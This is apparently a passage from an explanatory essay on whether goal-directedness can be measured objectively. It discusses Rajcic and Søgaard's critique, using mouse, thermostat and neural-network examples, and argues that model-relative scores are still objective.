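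MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to systems whose goals are unknown, such as a program that recommends content and may be trying to influence its users' preferences. They search a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If the set includes goals such as "do exactly what this program does", every deterministic program will get the highest possible score. As with the prize draw, the measure can be informative only if somebody restricts the set of goals first.

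### Is the measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by observing a system's behaviour or by looking inside it. They begin with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Searching gets it no more cheese than wandering does, so the measure can't distinguish the two. Similarly, if every move takes the mouse into a black hole, moving randomly gets it there as well as any other strategy.

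Giving zero to the mouse with the black hole seems right, because nothing the mouse does makes a difference. The missing cheese is a more serious problem, and it is the old problem of the woman who goes out for milk. If all the shops have sold out, her trip can't affect whether she gets milk, so she scores zero for her actual goal. We could instead assess her in the world as she believes it to be, where the shops have milk. The framework of McGregor and colleagues allows this, but the same freedom to choose the world also let us attribute goals to the rock. A good test would have to limit which beliefs we may attribute, perhaps to those the system could have formed from what it has sensed.

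Rajcic and Søgaard also say that tests of behaviour can fail to distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it. They discuss a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that may help. It first measures what a system can do, then how fully the system uses those abilities for a given task. A thermostat with a weak heater might do well on such a test, because it uses all the heat available even if the room never reaches 20 degrees.

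The strongest objection concerns how precisely to state a goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Experiments can answer some of these questions. The bacterium, for example, also moves towards chemicals that can't feed it, so it is not responding to food as such. But we can always draw a finer distinction that no experiment has yet tested, and for a simple enough system, there may be no further fact about what its goal is.

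They also add a second mouse. If both mice choose at the same moment and only the first to reach the cheese can have it, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle small cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that the measure will be practical outside toy examples, but it doesn't show that goals are subjective, since plenty of objective facts are impractical to calculate.

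The other approach is to look for goals inside a system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that two systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal mechanisms, so a detector that works on one may fail on another. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with nothing inside it that represents cheese.

To test the approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't directly encode their goals, but the result supports only the narrower conclusion that this kind of program couldn't find the task in the raw weights. Running each network on examples from both tasks would show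 which one it had learned, unless it sorted both equally well. Sorting data is also a very weak example of having a goal.

They have better evidence from animals, citing a study in which Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in the brains of mice track progress towards a goal. They take this to mean that a mouse need not represent the goal explicitly to reach it. If so, it would be a mistake to require every goal-directed system to represent its goal, a condition that Okasha had considered for organisms and that the bacterium seemed to fail.

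Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the model somebody has chosen for it. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents. They accept, however, that the existing measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

The score depends on the model, but it is still objective. A passenger walking down a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and both are objective. Similarly, once we have specified a goal, a set of possible actions and a rival explanation, how well the goal predicts a system's behaviour is a fact about the system. But we have no simple rule for converting one score into another, as we do for speeds. A ball scores 0.69 when the rival explanation predicts its movement by coin toss and zero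 when the rival uses knowledge of slopes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which comparison to use.
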